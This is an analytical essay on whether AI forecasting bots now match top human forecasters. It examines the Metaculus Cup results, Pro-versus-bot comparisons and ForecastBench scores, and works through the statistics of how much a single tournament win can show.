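Because the outcome won't be known until 2040, Alexander checked the 7% against two other forecasts. Preseen's agent gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on an ambiguity in the question's wording. The agreement is reassuring about the agent's competence, but the three forecasters read much the same evidence, so they could all be wrong together.

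### What the surveys of bot makers found

Metaculus has tried to separate the language model's effect on an agent's accuracy from the scaffold's by running bots that are identical except for the model. In the last quarter of 2024, it found that newer models were more accurate. Wilson and Bash similarly concluded in early 2025 that the model was the most important factor and that prompts and other additions brought only marginal gains. One bot that kept using GPT-4o fell from 17th to 44th, second to last, in a single quarter.

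Scaffolds seemed to add little to AI forecasters until simple bots began falling behind in the second half of 2025. A simple bot using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of that year. The best simple bot came only 14th that fall and, Metaculus reports, 18th in spring 2026, even though its model had improved.

Metaculus also surveys the people who build the bots, and 39 of them, including 29 prize winners, answered in fall 2025. Of the 39, 34 were using one of the most advanced models, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone has a good model. The five best bots beat a simple bot with a comparable model by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. Models alone were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added as much as roughly nine months of model improvement.

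In that survey, some parts of a scaffold also seemed to help. Among the prize winners, bots that kept their forecasts within set limits tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), as did bots that calculated base rates rigorously (0.38).

Neither result held up. For spring 2026, Metaculus took the 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions and compared 33 of their features with their scores.

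| Feature | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | +0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or prediction markets | +0.34 |
| Collected text directly from web pages | +0.33 |
| Hours spent developing the bot | +0.32 |
| Calculated base rates | +0.02 |
| Capped forecasts | −0.03 |
| Averaged several forecasts | −0.19 |
| Made forecasts more extreme with a formula | −0.30 |

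Each of the first four features would have been statistically significant by the usual standard if Metaculus had tested it alone. But with 33 features, one or two would be expected to meet that standard by luck. After Metaculus corrected for this, none was significant.

Base rates and averaging may still be useful. In the fall, 86% of the prize winners averaged their forecasts, and if nearly all bots do, there are few left to compare them with. The features also go together. For example, the people who pay for the newest model may be the same people who spend months fixing bugs. The result for more extreme forecasts was negative, although this adjustment helped a lot in earlier work. Perhaps newer models hedge less, so the adjustment no longer helps, but the evidence is too thin to say.

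In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model but different search setups, and their scores differed no more than would be expected by chance. Hobbyists built seven of the tournament's ten best bots.

### Alexander's essay of July 2026

Alexander gave the essay a title that read like an announcement, but concluded more cautiously that the best bots and the best humans were "too close to clearly tell apart". If forced to guess, Alexander would put the bots very slightly ahead in finance and the humans very slightly ahead in everything else.

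Part of the case was an extrapolation from Metaculus's skill scale, which rates ordinary models and sets GPT-4o at zero. Alexander extended the trend to July 2026, added nine months of progress to account for a good scaffold, and got about 31 for the best AI systems, compared with 36 for the Pro forecasters. At a gain of 0.9 points a month, the bots would catch up in about six months. But the estimate for scaffolds was about nine months old, and people in the field told Alexander it was now too low. A few top human forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

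The other part was the Cup, where Preseen had just come third behind two humans and bots were doing well in the summer contest. Alexander acknowledged that luck plays a big role, and the standings supported that. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again that summer, and Preseen's bot had dropped to 40th.

The essay's most striking evidence, two founders' claims about their returns, is also its weakest. One founder, whom Alexander doesn't name, said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them, but the essay includes no trading records, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. Even if the claims are true, they don't show that the bots forecast better than the best humans. Alexander points out that a bot can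 bet on hundreds of small markets a week, while a person needs hours to find and analyze a single mispriced one. Preseen's bot provided better evidence with a public result, finishing first in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions, ahead of all the humans.

Alexander disclosed that he had help from the companies. FutureSearch, which made the stock market claim, gave him access to its agent, and he called his closing section, on how readers could try it, "sort of" an advertisement. His follow-up in Astral Codex Ten, *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, included a graph to which Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch had added the scaffolded systems, a conflict of interest Alexander also pointed out. The post put the best AI at about 30 and professional superforecasters at about 35, though some of the figures were guesses. It gave 70–30 odds that AI would go far beyond the best humans instead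 of leveling off near them.

By November, Alexander no longer put humans ahead on traditional forecasting questions.

### Why de Neufville changed his mind

In "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", an essay published on July 31, 2025, Robert de Neufville argued that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. Mantic came eighth in the Cup that ended a few weeks later. On August 22, 2026, de Neufville wrote that this had probably been true at the time, but that AI was now close to human performance. The Pros had beaten the best bots by a wide margin in mid-2025, and Wilson shows that the margin had almost vanished by spring 2026.

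De Neufville gave two reasons. He had doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but then they began solving important open problems in mathematics. He had also come to think judgment matters less in forecasting than he had believed.

Language models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people pick up simply by living, and de Neufville still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than ours. But he suggests that human forecasters often use judgment as a shortcut because the full analysis would take too long. A language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis.

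Two small cases show that either people or bots can judge a question better. Before the 2025 Super Bowl, the Pros gave a 78% chance that Elon Musk would attend, because he had attended the previous two years and was close to Donald Trump. The bots found no report that he was planning to go and gave 20%. He didn't go. In January 2026, Delphi gave a 27% chance that an embattled British police chief, Craig Guildford, would resign. Flahavan thought it was clear by then that Guildford would go, and he left within hours. He retired, though, so Delphi may have been right under strict criteria. Delphi's public version uses a small, cheap model, so this case is weak evidence about the best agents.

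The spring survey slightly supports de Neufville's view. Bot makers who concentrated on research tended to do better than those who concentrated on reasoning, though the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's strong showing is harder to interpret, because a better model improves both an agent's research and its reasoning.

Others expected people to keep an advantage where data are scarce. Warren Hatch runs Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of Tetlock's project and sells human forecasts. He told The Guardian in 2025 that AI would excel at questions such as monthly inflation rates, while humans would stay ahead on questions that required more judgment. Gardner suspected that Hatch was right but said he might be biased, because he and Tetlock had reached nearly the same conclusion in 2015.

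De Neufville has the opposite interest, since he works with Preseen. That may have influenced his view, but it also let him see up close how an agent fails. Some agents can't read web pages that depend on JavaScript, which should be easy to fix. They also misapply probability at times, trust their own reasoning too much and miss connections that other forecasters would make. He notes that human forecasters also have these last three problems.

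De Neufville published his reversal with little more than a week of August left in the summer Cup. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, about 40 ahead of the highest-ranked human, Ben Shindel.

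## The Summer 2026 Cup and how much one win can show

AI systems finished first and second in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Mantic won, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian article whose title begins "Mantic beat 676 superforecasters". An AI agent writes Eclibra's articles, so this is weak evidence that Mantic won, although a win would fit its earlier results. Eclibra doesn't name the runner-up or give the final scores.

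The headline is wrong about who competed. In the text, the 676 are entrants, only some of them professional forecasters, who gave probabilities for about 60 events.

Toby Shevlane, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, founded Mantic in 2024 with Ben Day. Eclibra writes that Mantic builds on other companies' language models, including GPT-6 and Kimi K3, and has given some of its models extra training on forecasting questions. Mantic announced $25 million in investment on September 18, 2026.

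### The standings on August 20

The last detailed standings before the finish come from a screenshot that de Neufville published. They are not the final result.

| Place on August 20 | Entrant | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes | Bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | Human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | Human | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi | Bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI | Bot | 533.0 |

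If Eclibra is right about the winner, Mantic made up 128 points on laertes in the final stretch. That isn't very surprising, because the August totals covered only questions that had already resolved, and some Cup questions stay open until the season ends. If one forecaster says 90% throughout a single question, another says 25%, and the event happens, the first gains about 128 points on the second. The 40-point gap between laertes and Ben Shindel is what a forecaster who says 90% on such a question gains on one who says 60%.

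Laertes or cassi may have come second in the end, but the August table can't settle that.

### How much of a Cup score is luck

Take two forecasters who answer the same 60 yes/no questions. One always says 60%, the other always says 70%, and the true chance is 65% every time, so they are equally good. Each event that happens gives the second forecaster a lead of 15.4 points, and each one that doesn't happen costs 28.8. Over many seasons these nearly cancel out. In any one season, though, the standard deviation of the gap between their totals is about 163 points:

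(15.4 + 28.8) × √(0.65 × 0.35) × √60 ≈ 163

The gaps between laertes and both Shindel and Mantic on August 20 were smaller than that. (Like the earlier fifty-question example, this is only a rough guide.)

The same assumptions give an idea of how often the best entrant wins. If two entrants' luck is independent, a standard deviation of 163 for the gap between their totals means about 115 for each total. Suppose ten entrants have a realistic chance of winning, nine are equally skilled, and the tenth is better by 1.9 points a question, or 115 points over the season. The tenth would win only about 34% of the time. With an advantage of 5 points a question, it would win about 83% of the time.

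So one Cup is a better test for a large advantage than for a small one. If the best human had been 5 points a question better than every other contender, a bot would have had at most a 17% chance of winning. The result is therefore some evidence that no human entrant had an advantage that large, but much weaker evidence about who was slightly ahead.

### How often bots would take the top two places by chance

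Suppose there are ten equally skilled contenders and five of them are bots, the same split as in the top ten on August 20. A bot then wins half the time. If a bot wins, four of the nine remaining contenders are bots, so the chance that bots take both top places is

5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22%

Humans would also take both places 22% of the time, and humans and AI would take one each the other 56%. On these assumptions, the summer Cup's result would occur in more than one season in five even if AI were no better than people.

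Other assumptions give quite different answers.

| Assumption | A bot comes first | Bots come first and second |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal contenders, five of them bots | 50% | 22% |
| The same, but scores within each group have a correlation of 0.5 | 50% | 34% |
| The same, but the five bots always make identical forecasts | 17% | 17% |
| One bot is twice as likely to win as each other contender | 55% | 26% |
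| Each bot is twice as likely to win as each human | 67% | 41% |
| Each bot is half as likely to win as each human | 33% | 10% |
| Fifty equal contenders, five of them bots | 10% | 0.8% |

The calculation in the first row doesn't require the contenders' scores to be independent, because a surprising summer that hurts all ten equally leaves their order unchanged. It does matter if bots tend to do well or badly as a group, and they probably do, because many of them use similar language models and the same news. If human forecasters resemble each other to the same degree, a bot still wins half the time, but the chance of bots taking both places rises to about 34%.

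If only the bots resemble each other, the effect on first place is reversed. Five bots with identical forecasts amount to one competitor against five independent humans, so they finish first one time in six, and when they do, they take both places.

In the rows with unequal contenders, each contender has a weight, and its chance of coming first is that weight divided by the total. The chance of coming second is calculated the same way after removing the winner. If each bot has a weight of 2 and each human a weight of 1, the chance that bots take the top two places is 10/15 × 8/13, or 41%.

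That is less than twice the 22% for equal contenders. Someone who was evenly split beforehand between thinking each bot was as likely to win as each human and thinking each bot was twice as likely should have moved from 50% to about 65% on the second possibility, which is a modest update. Even if each bot was only half as likely to win as each human, bots would take the top two places in about one season in ten.

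The last row is there because the split of five and five is partly circular. Bots made up half of the top ten in August because they had forecast well all summer. If five of fifty serious, equally skilled entrants were bots when the season began, bots would take both top places less than 1% of the time. The summer result is therefore strong evidence that the leading bots are better than a typical regular participant, as the earlier Cups had already suggested, but only weak evidence that they are better than the best humans.

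A single win is even weaker evidence about any one company. In the first row, AI wins half the time, but each bot wins only 10% of the time. Newspapers report the season's best AI system after the season ends, and a different one may lead next time. Preseen's bot, the best in the spring Cup, had dropped far down the rankings by the summer.

### Who was competing, and how often they updated

In 2025, after Mantic placed eighth, Ben Wilson of Metaculus pointed out other limits of the Cup. He cautioned in a Time article, quoted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), that the contest had only 60 questions, that most entrants were amateurs, that some of them answered just a handful of questions, and that entrants earn points for coverage.

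Counting casual entrants makes the win sound bigger than it was. In each of the previous three Cups, only 42 to 54 entrants forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. If the summer of 2026 was similar, Mantic had about 50 serious rivals rather than 676.

Casual entrants' poor forecasts lower the average that the peer score subtracts. But they lower it for everybody who answered the same question, so the gap between a bot and a serious human hardly changes.

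The ranking can change when forecasters answer different numbers of questions. A person who averages 14 points on 45 questions finishes with 630. A bot that averages 11 points on all 60 finishes with 660 and wins, despite being less accurate on the questions it answered.

Updating works the same way. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and on the tenth day news comes out that should raise the forecast from 30% to 90%. A bot reads the news and updates immediately. A person would draw exactly the same conclusion but doesn't look at the question for a week. If the event happens, that week costs the person

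7/30 × 100 × ln(0.90 / 0.30) ≈ 26 points

Two delays like this would cost more than the 40 points that separated laertes and Shindel.

Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the Cup is supposed to measure. Businesses that use forecasts want current ones, so a bot that always keeps up with the news is more useful to them than a person with better judgment who only updates at weekends. But a win that comes from constant updating doesn't show that the bot has better judgment. Testing that would require both sides to forecast at the same time.

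The two sides also had different reasons to enter. Mantic was about to announce a large investment, and a high place in a public contest is good advertising for a company that sells forecasts. The humans were competing for part of a $5,000 prize pool. The best human forecasters may well have had better uses for four months of their time, and nobody selected the entrants to make sure the strongest took part.

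De Neufville made roughly this point in August when he described the bots' recent tournament placings as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He thought AI could no longer be easily dismissed, but that the placings didn't prove it was equal to human forecasters. Given his work with Preseen, he had no obvious commercial reason to play the results down.

The bots probably beat some humans who had help from AI, which makes the win more impressive. But the bots may have drawn on the human crowd's forecasts through the Community Prediction.

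### Results over several seasons

A run of high placings is better evidence than one win because luck is less likely to produce several than one. The best bot finished fourth in fall 2025, third in spring 2026 and first in summer 2026. If five of fifty equally skilled regulars were bots, as the last row of the table assumes, at least one bot would finish fourth or better in 35% of seasons, third or better in 28%, and first in 10%. If luck is also independent from one season to the next, the chance of bots doing at least that well in all three seasons is about 1%.

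The best bot's place also improved steadily over the five contests from June 2025 to the summer of 2026. If only luck had changed, every order of those five results would be equally likely, and the chance of a steady improvement would be 1 in 120. Some of the improvement could be due to more bots entering, since the best of twenty will usually place higher than the best of five even if no single bot gets better. That can't explain Mantic's own rise from eighth to fourth to first, though that rise was interrupted in spring 2026, when Preseen finished ahead of it.

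These results make it hard to believe that the best bots are only as good as strong amateurs and got lucky this summer. But one would expect a run of high places even if the bots were only level with the best humans, or slightly behind them. If five of ten equally skilled contenders are bots, at least one bot will finish in the top four about 98% of the time.

A human could easily win the fall 2026 Cup. If five of ten equal contenders were bots, a human would win half the time, so a human win would not show that AI had fallen behind again. Counting wins is a slow way to compare the two. If each bot were twice as likely to win as each human, bots would win 67% of Cups instead of 50%, and the expected difference would take about 36 seasons to reach twice its standard error, or twelve years at three seasons a year. Comparing scores question by question uses far more of the information, and Wilson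 found no significant difference in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison of bots with Pro forecasters.

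## The Economist's claim that another human skill has fallen to AI

The Economist reported the Cup result on September 16, 2026, under the headline "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". It presented the win as another domain of human intelligence falling to AI. This section discusses only the headline and that framing, not the arguments in the article's body.

The headline claims only that AI beats some top forecasters, not that it equals the best of them. That is much more modest than the framing, which is that forecasting as a whole has fallen to AI. The headline's claim is true even by a stricter standard than the Cup. When Wilson ranked bots and Metaculus's Pro forecasters together for summer 2026, six of the ten Pros finished behind at least one bot.

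Alexander goes further in his November essay, where he puts AI level with or ahead of the best humans on traditional questions. The Economist's claim that another human skill has fallen to AI seems stronger still.

### What counted as falling in chess and Go

Chess and Go each had a recognized best player, so the obvious test for a program was a match against that player. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in May 1997. That didn't settle whether computers were better at chess, since Kasparov's successor, Vladimir Kramnik, drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. He lost to a later version in 2006 without winning a game. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and a stronger version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 the next year. Today nobody expects a human to win a match against a good program at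 either game.

Forecasting has no world champion who has to defend a title, and the Cup's human entrants chose to take part. Forecasting is also more varied than chess, where a good program can play any position. A program that forecasts elections well may be poor at forecasting the effects of a new law.

### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

Forecasting's closest equivalent to a championship match is the comparison between bots and Pros in Metaculus's FutureEval programme. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring 2026 round. That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros forecast on 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus had picked at random, subject to some scheduling constraints.

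The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots and scored both sides on the forecasts that stood when the question closed. So, unlike in the Cup, a bot couldn't copy the humans or gain by updating every morning for months.

Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros weren't given and taking the top ten. Choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would have partly rewarded luck on the same questions used to score the team. On a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

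Here are the bot team's head-to-head scores against the Pros, in points per question. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
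| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

(The summer interval is a calculation from the published p-value, explained below.)

These scores are easier to picture as ratios. Dividing a score by 100 and undoing the logarithm gives the typical ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros':

April–June 2025: e^(−0.2003) ≈ 0.82

Summer 2026: e^(−0.0026) ≈ 0.997

So in the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave what actually happened about 18% less probability than the Pros did. If the Pros said 60%, that would mean 49% for the bots. In summer 2026 it would mean 59.8%. (On numeric questions the scores compare the heights of curves, so the translation is looser there.)

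The bots' scores got worse before they got better, which surprised Metaculus at the time. Part of the reason may be that the 2024 rounds had only yes/no questions, while 2025 brought in numeric and multiple-choice questions, which bots were bad at. The Pros had also been practicing as a team, and those whom Metaculus asked said this had helped them more than AI tools had. However, the intervals are so wide that the bots' true score could have been about −15 in all four seasons.

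Nearly all the improvement came between June 2025 and spring 2026, and there was no Pro comparison in between. The best bot's place in the Cup rose from 8th in summer 2025 to 3rd in spring 2026.

### Why a tie doesn't prove equality

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, meaning that if the two teams were exactly equal, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction about 93.5% of the time. That does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are equal. In a small enough test, almost any two forecasters will show "no significant difference".

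What matters is how large a difference the test could have missed. A gap of 0.26 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring one, but it is also less precise. The Pros could really have been 5 points a question better, and so could the bots. In the earlier calculation with ten contenders, an advantage of 5 points was enough to win the Cup about 83% of the time. (Cup scores are averages over a question's lifetime, so the two scales match only roughly.)

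To show that two forecasters are practically equal, one has to choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If the limit is 5 points, the spring result just passes and the summer result fails. Pooling both seasons, assuming the teams' relative skill didn't change, puts the Pros ahead by about 1 point, with an interval from 4.1 points ahead to 2.1 behind. That is strong evidence that the wide gap of 2025 has gone, but it isn't evidence that the bots have moved ahead.

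A small lead would take a long time to confirm. If the Pros really were 1.25 points better and scores varied as much as they did in spring, their expected lead would reach twice its standard error after about 840 questions, or between eight and nine seasons at 99 questions a season.

In spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, generally by a small margin, but the bots made up the difference in the average because many of their wins were larger. If each side were equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

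One possible explanation is that the bots hedged more. Suppose the Pros give each of several unlikely events a 5% chance and the bots give each 10%. Each time an event doesn't happen, the Pros gain 5.4 points. When one does, the bots gain 69. The two sides tie if about one event in 14 happens, even though the Pros score better on the other 13. Metaculus doesn't say whether this happened in spring, and it could equally be that the bots sometimes found information the Pros missed.

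### The best individuals are still human

The team result compares two pools. The Pros look better when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. They took all of the top ten places in the second quarter of 2025, nine in spring 2026, and six, including the top four, in summer 2026.

If the ten Pros and the ten best bots were equally skilled and their luck independent, Pros would take the first four places only about 4% of the time. This figure probably overstates the evidence that the Pros are more skilled, because the spring rules let them read each other's forecasts. They would therefore tend to do well or badly together, and each Pro's score partly reflects the help of nine colleagues. Metaculus also cautions that the more individuals it ranks, the more likely luck is to put one of them in the wrong place.

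The ranking is by total score, which hurts bots that skip questions. In spring, one of Preseen's bots averaged 23.2 points a question, a higher average than six of the Pros, but it finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35.

Mantic's bot answered all 99 and came 19th, averaging 12.9 points to the best Pro's 25.3. If Mantic did win the summer Cup, as Eclibra reported, it did so only months after trailing all ten Pros. It may have improved a lot in the meantime, been lucky, or gained from the Cup's reward for constant updating.

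Pooling forecasts greatly improved the bots' score. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, compared with −1.25 for the ten together. Adding more bots eventually lowers the score, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The near-tie with the Pros was therefore achieved by a selected group of rival systems, which someone who buys forecasts from one company doesn't get. The claim that AI equals the best forecasters is about right for the best bots as a team. For single bots against the best single humans, it was probably still slightly too strong in summer 2026 and would have been much further off six months earlier.

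By the standard of Deep Blue's match with Kasparov, forecasting hasn't fallen. The better comparison is Kramnik's draw in 2002, and that didn't last.

### Conditional forecasts

Even a clear win over the Pros would apply only to the kind of question that Metaculus asks. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warned of two kinds of problem with claims that AI matched human forecasters. Outcomes may leak, and a good test score may not carry over to forecasting in the real world. Live tournaments largely avoid the first problem but do less about the second, because their questions must be clearly resolvable within a few months.

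Alexander declares the contest on traditional questions more or less over. Most of his essay is about how far the bots' success will carry over to other kinds of questions, starting with conditional forecasts.

A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens. In Alexander's example, the question is how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Governments and businesses often need such forecasts to compare the likely consequences of the actions they could take.

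Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance of a crash if the Democrats win and 8% if they lose. After the election, only one of those numbers can be checked. The four-point difference, which is what the person asking wanted to know, is never scored directly. Prediction markets have an extra problem because they must refund all bets if the condition isn't met.

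Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander writes that the models didn't seem to fully understand the concept. He doesn't say what they got wrong, but one easy mistake is to give the chance that both things happen. If the Democrats have a 50% chance of winning, and a crash has a 12% chance if they win, the chance of both is only 6%.

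FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all now offer conditional forecasts. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at making them, and wouldn't guess whether it was better than an average smart person. This was their opinion, and the models have improved since the test. The institute is preparing a new benchmark and expects better measurements within a few months. For now, there is no good evidence that AI has caught up on these questions.

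### Causal forecasts

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone making a decision. Alexander points out that voters might elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. A bad economy would be more likely after a Democratic win even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Here the election has no influence at all on the economy of 2027.

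| Economy in 2026 | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

With these numbers, the 2027 economy is bad 53% of the time after a Democratic win and 33% of the time after a Republican one. Both conditional forecasts are exactly right, but a voter would be completely wrong to take the 20-point gap as the effect of voting Democratic.

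The remedy is to forecast each row separately. Among the cases where the economy of 2026 was bad, the chance for 2027 is 70% whoever wins, so the apparent effect disappears. In reality there would be many variables to account for, such as wars, tariffs and interest rates, and ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations. It would be unreasonable to ask human forecasters to go through them all, but Alexander notes that an AI could do it for a somewhat higher bill. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

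This is one of the better reasons to think AI could become useful in a way that human forecasters never were. But being able to work through 1,024 combinations doesn't help an AI choose which ten variables to use. Part of the false effect remains if it leaves out an important one, and it may hide a real effect by including something that the election itself changes, such as tariffs passed by the winners.

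Nobody can rerun a real election to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change only one thing and play on many times. For example, they could have one country declare war in half of the runs and compare how often it collapses with and without the war. This gives them a true answer they can use to score causal forecasts.

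The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but Alexander thinks the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions might be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. A good result in Freeciv would show that an AI understands what a causal question means, but it would be much weaker evidence that the AI knows what tariffs do.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander also asks whether AI can forecast AI. The best forecasters, both human and AI, have a poor record at forecasting AI. One of their underestimates, according to Alexander, was the 5% chance they gave in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Head to head, a forecaster who gives 5% to something that happens loses by 230 points to one who gives it 50%.

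A single miss at 5% proves little, but this one fits a pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress.

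Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think anything unusual needs explaining. They have a point, because such misses aren't independent, and dozens of them may amount to little more than one error about the speed of progress.

Still, a likely reason good forecasters would do badly here is that they lean on the past and expect most things to stay as they are. Metaculus prompts its own simple bots to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That advice is sensible when about two-thirds of yes/no questions resolve No, but bad for forecasting something that keeps speeding up.

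People who simply extended the trends did better. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, but most of its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo argues that the future of AI increasingly depends on these non-technical areas. If so, a forecaster would need both ways of thinking and would need to know when to switch, which no tournament has tested separately.

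### Questions with few precedents

Good Judgment Inc. has a broader complaint about the questions in AI forecasting tests. Its *Not So Fast* gives the example of whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can resolve from climate records. The company says its clients bring new geopolitical situations, emerging risks and problems with little data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in saying this. The complaint is aimed at ForecastBench, but Metaculus's questions, which people write by hand, cover a wider range.

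But the objection partly applies to Metaculus too. The spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, whereas the accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell toward chance on forecasts three to five years ahead. If de Neufville is right that the bots succeed because they research historical frequencies thoroughly, they may do less well on questions with little history to find. Nobody knows whether humans would do better on such questions, and for long-range ones, such as Alexander's about colds, it will take years to find out.

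## Tim Harford on how accurate AI forecasters are

Harford's column appeared in the Financial Times on September 16, 2026, the same day as The Economist's article, and on his own website on October 15. The column's evidence on accuracy comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench instead of the Metaculus Cup. ForecastBench has its own weaknesses, but it scores each forecast as it stood on one due date, so it doesn't reward constant updating as the Cup does.

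Harford reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI forecasters 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models with no special tuning a little over 61. Someone who was always certain and always right would score 100, and someone who always said 50% would score 50.

### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 yes/no questions about future events. Half are "market questions" from four sites where people forecast or bet: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program writes by filling in templates with data on armed conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia records. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025. One market question was whether a human would set foot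 on Mars by 2030, and one dataset question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than its average over the past year.

On each dataset question, forecasters give up to eight probabilities, for dates between a week and ten years away. The overall score weights the two kinds of question equally.

The human scores come from the summer of 2024, when Karger, Chen and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public for *ForecastBench* (2024) through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site that finds people for research studies. Each spent about an hour on 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. Another group of 39 superforecasters had nine days. They also began with 20 questions each, but about halfway through they could read each other's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions.

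Karger and colleagues didn't score individuals. They took the median forecast on each question, from an average of 49 members of the public or eight superforecasters. So 68.9 isn't the score of a "typical superforecaster", as Harford has it, but of a small panel, and panels usually do better than their members. Suppose two people give 60% and 90% to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, while the forecast halfway between them, 75%, scores 0.0625. Matching the panel is therefore harder than matching a typical member. (The best AI systems also pool several forecasts, so this isn't quite one machine against a crowd.)

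Good Judgment Inc. thinks the panel was too weak, and complains in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters had too many questions, too little time and no teams. The complaint about teams is only partly fair, given the discussion stage. The company has a better point about the number of forecasters, since even its most basic orders use at least 16 superforecasters per question.

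In 2024 the panel was clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the market questions, that model had access to the current market forecasts. The best model without access to them scored 0.136.

### What a score of 68.9 means

Harford explains the scale with an example. A forecaster would also get 68.9 by giving 68.9% to a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to another list of events that all didn't. The error is 0.311 every time, and 1 − 0.311 is 0.689. His examples therefore fit this formula:

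index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

They would fit an index based on the average error equally well, because all the errors in each one are the same size. The two formulas give different results when errors vary. With errors of 0.1 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, the average error gives 70 and the square root of the Brier score gives 64. The index uses the square root, according to the benchmark's documentation. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the scale with that definition in March 2026 and called it the "Brier Index".

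Rearranging the formula gives Brier score = (1 − index/100)², so Harford's four figures convert as follows. The last two columns show how far each forecaster is from the score for always saying 50% towards a perfect score.

| Forecaster | Index | Brier score | Progress on the index | Progress on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 68.9 | 0.097 | 38% | 61% |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 | 38% | 61% |
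| Public (median) | 62.8 | 0.138 | 26% | 45% |
| Untuned language models | 61 | 0.152 | 22% | 39% |

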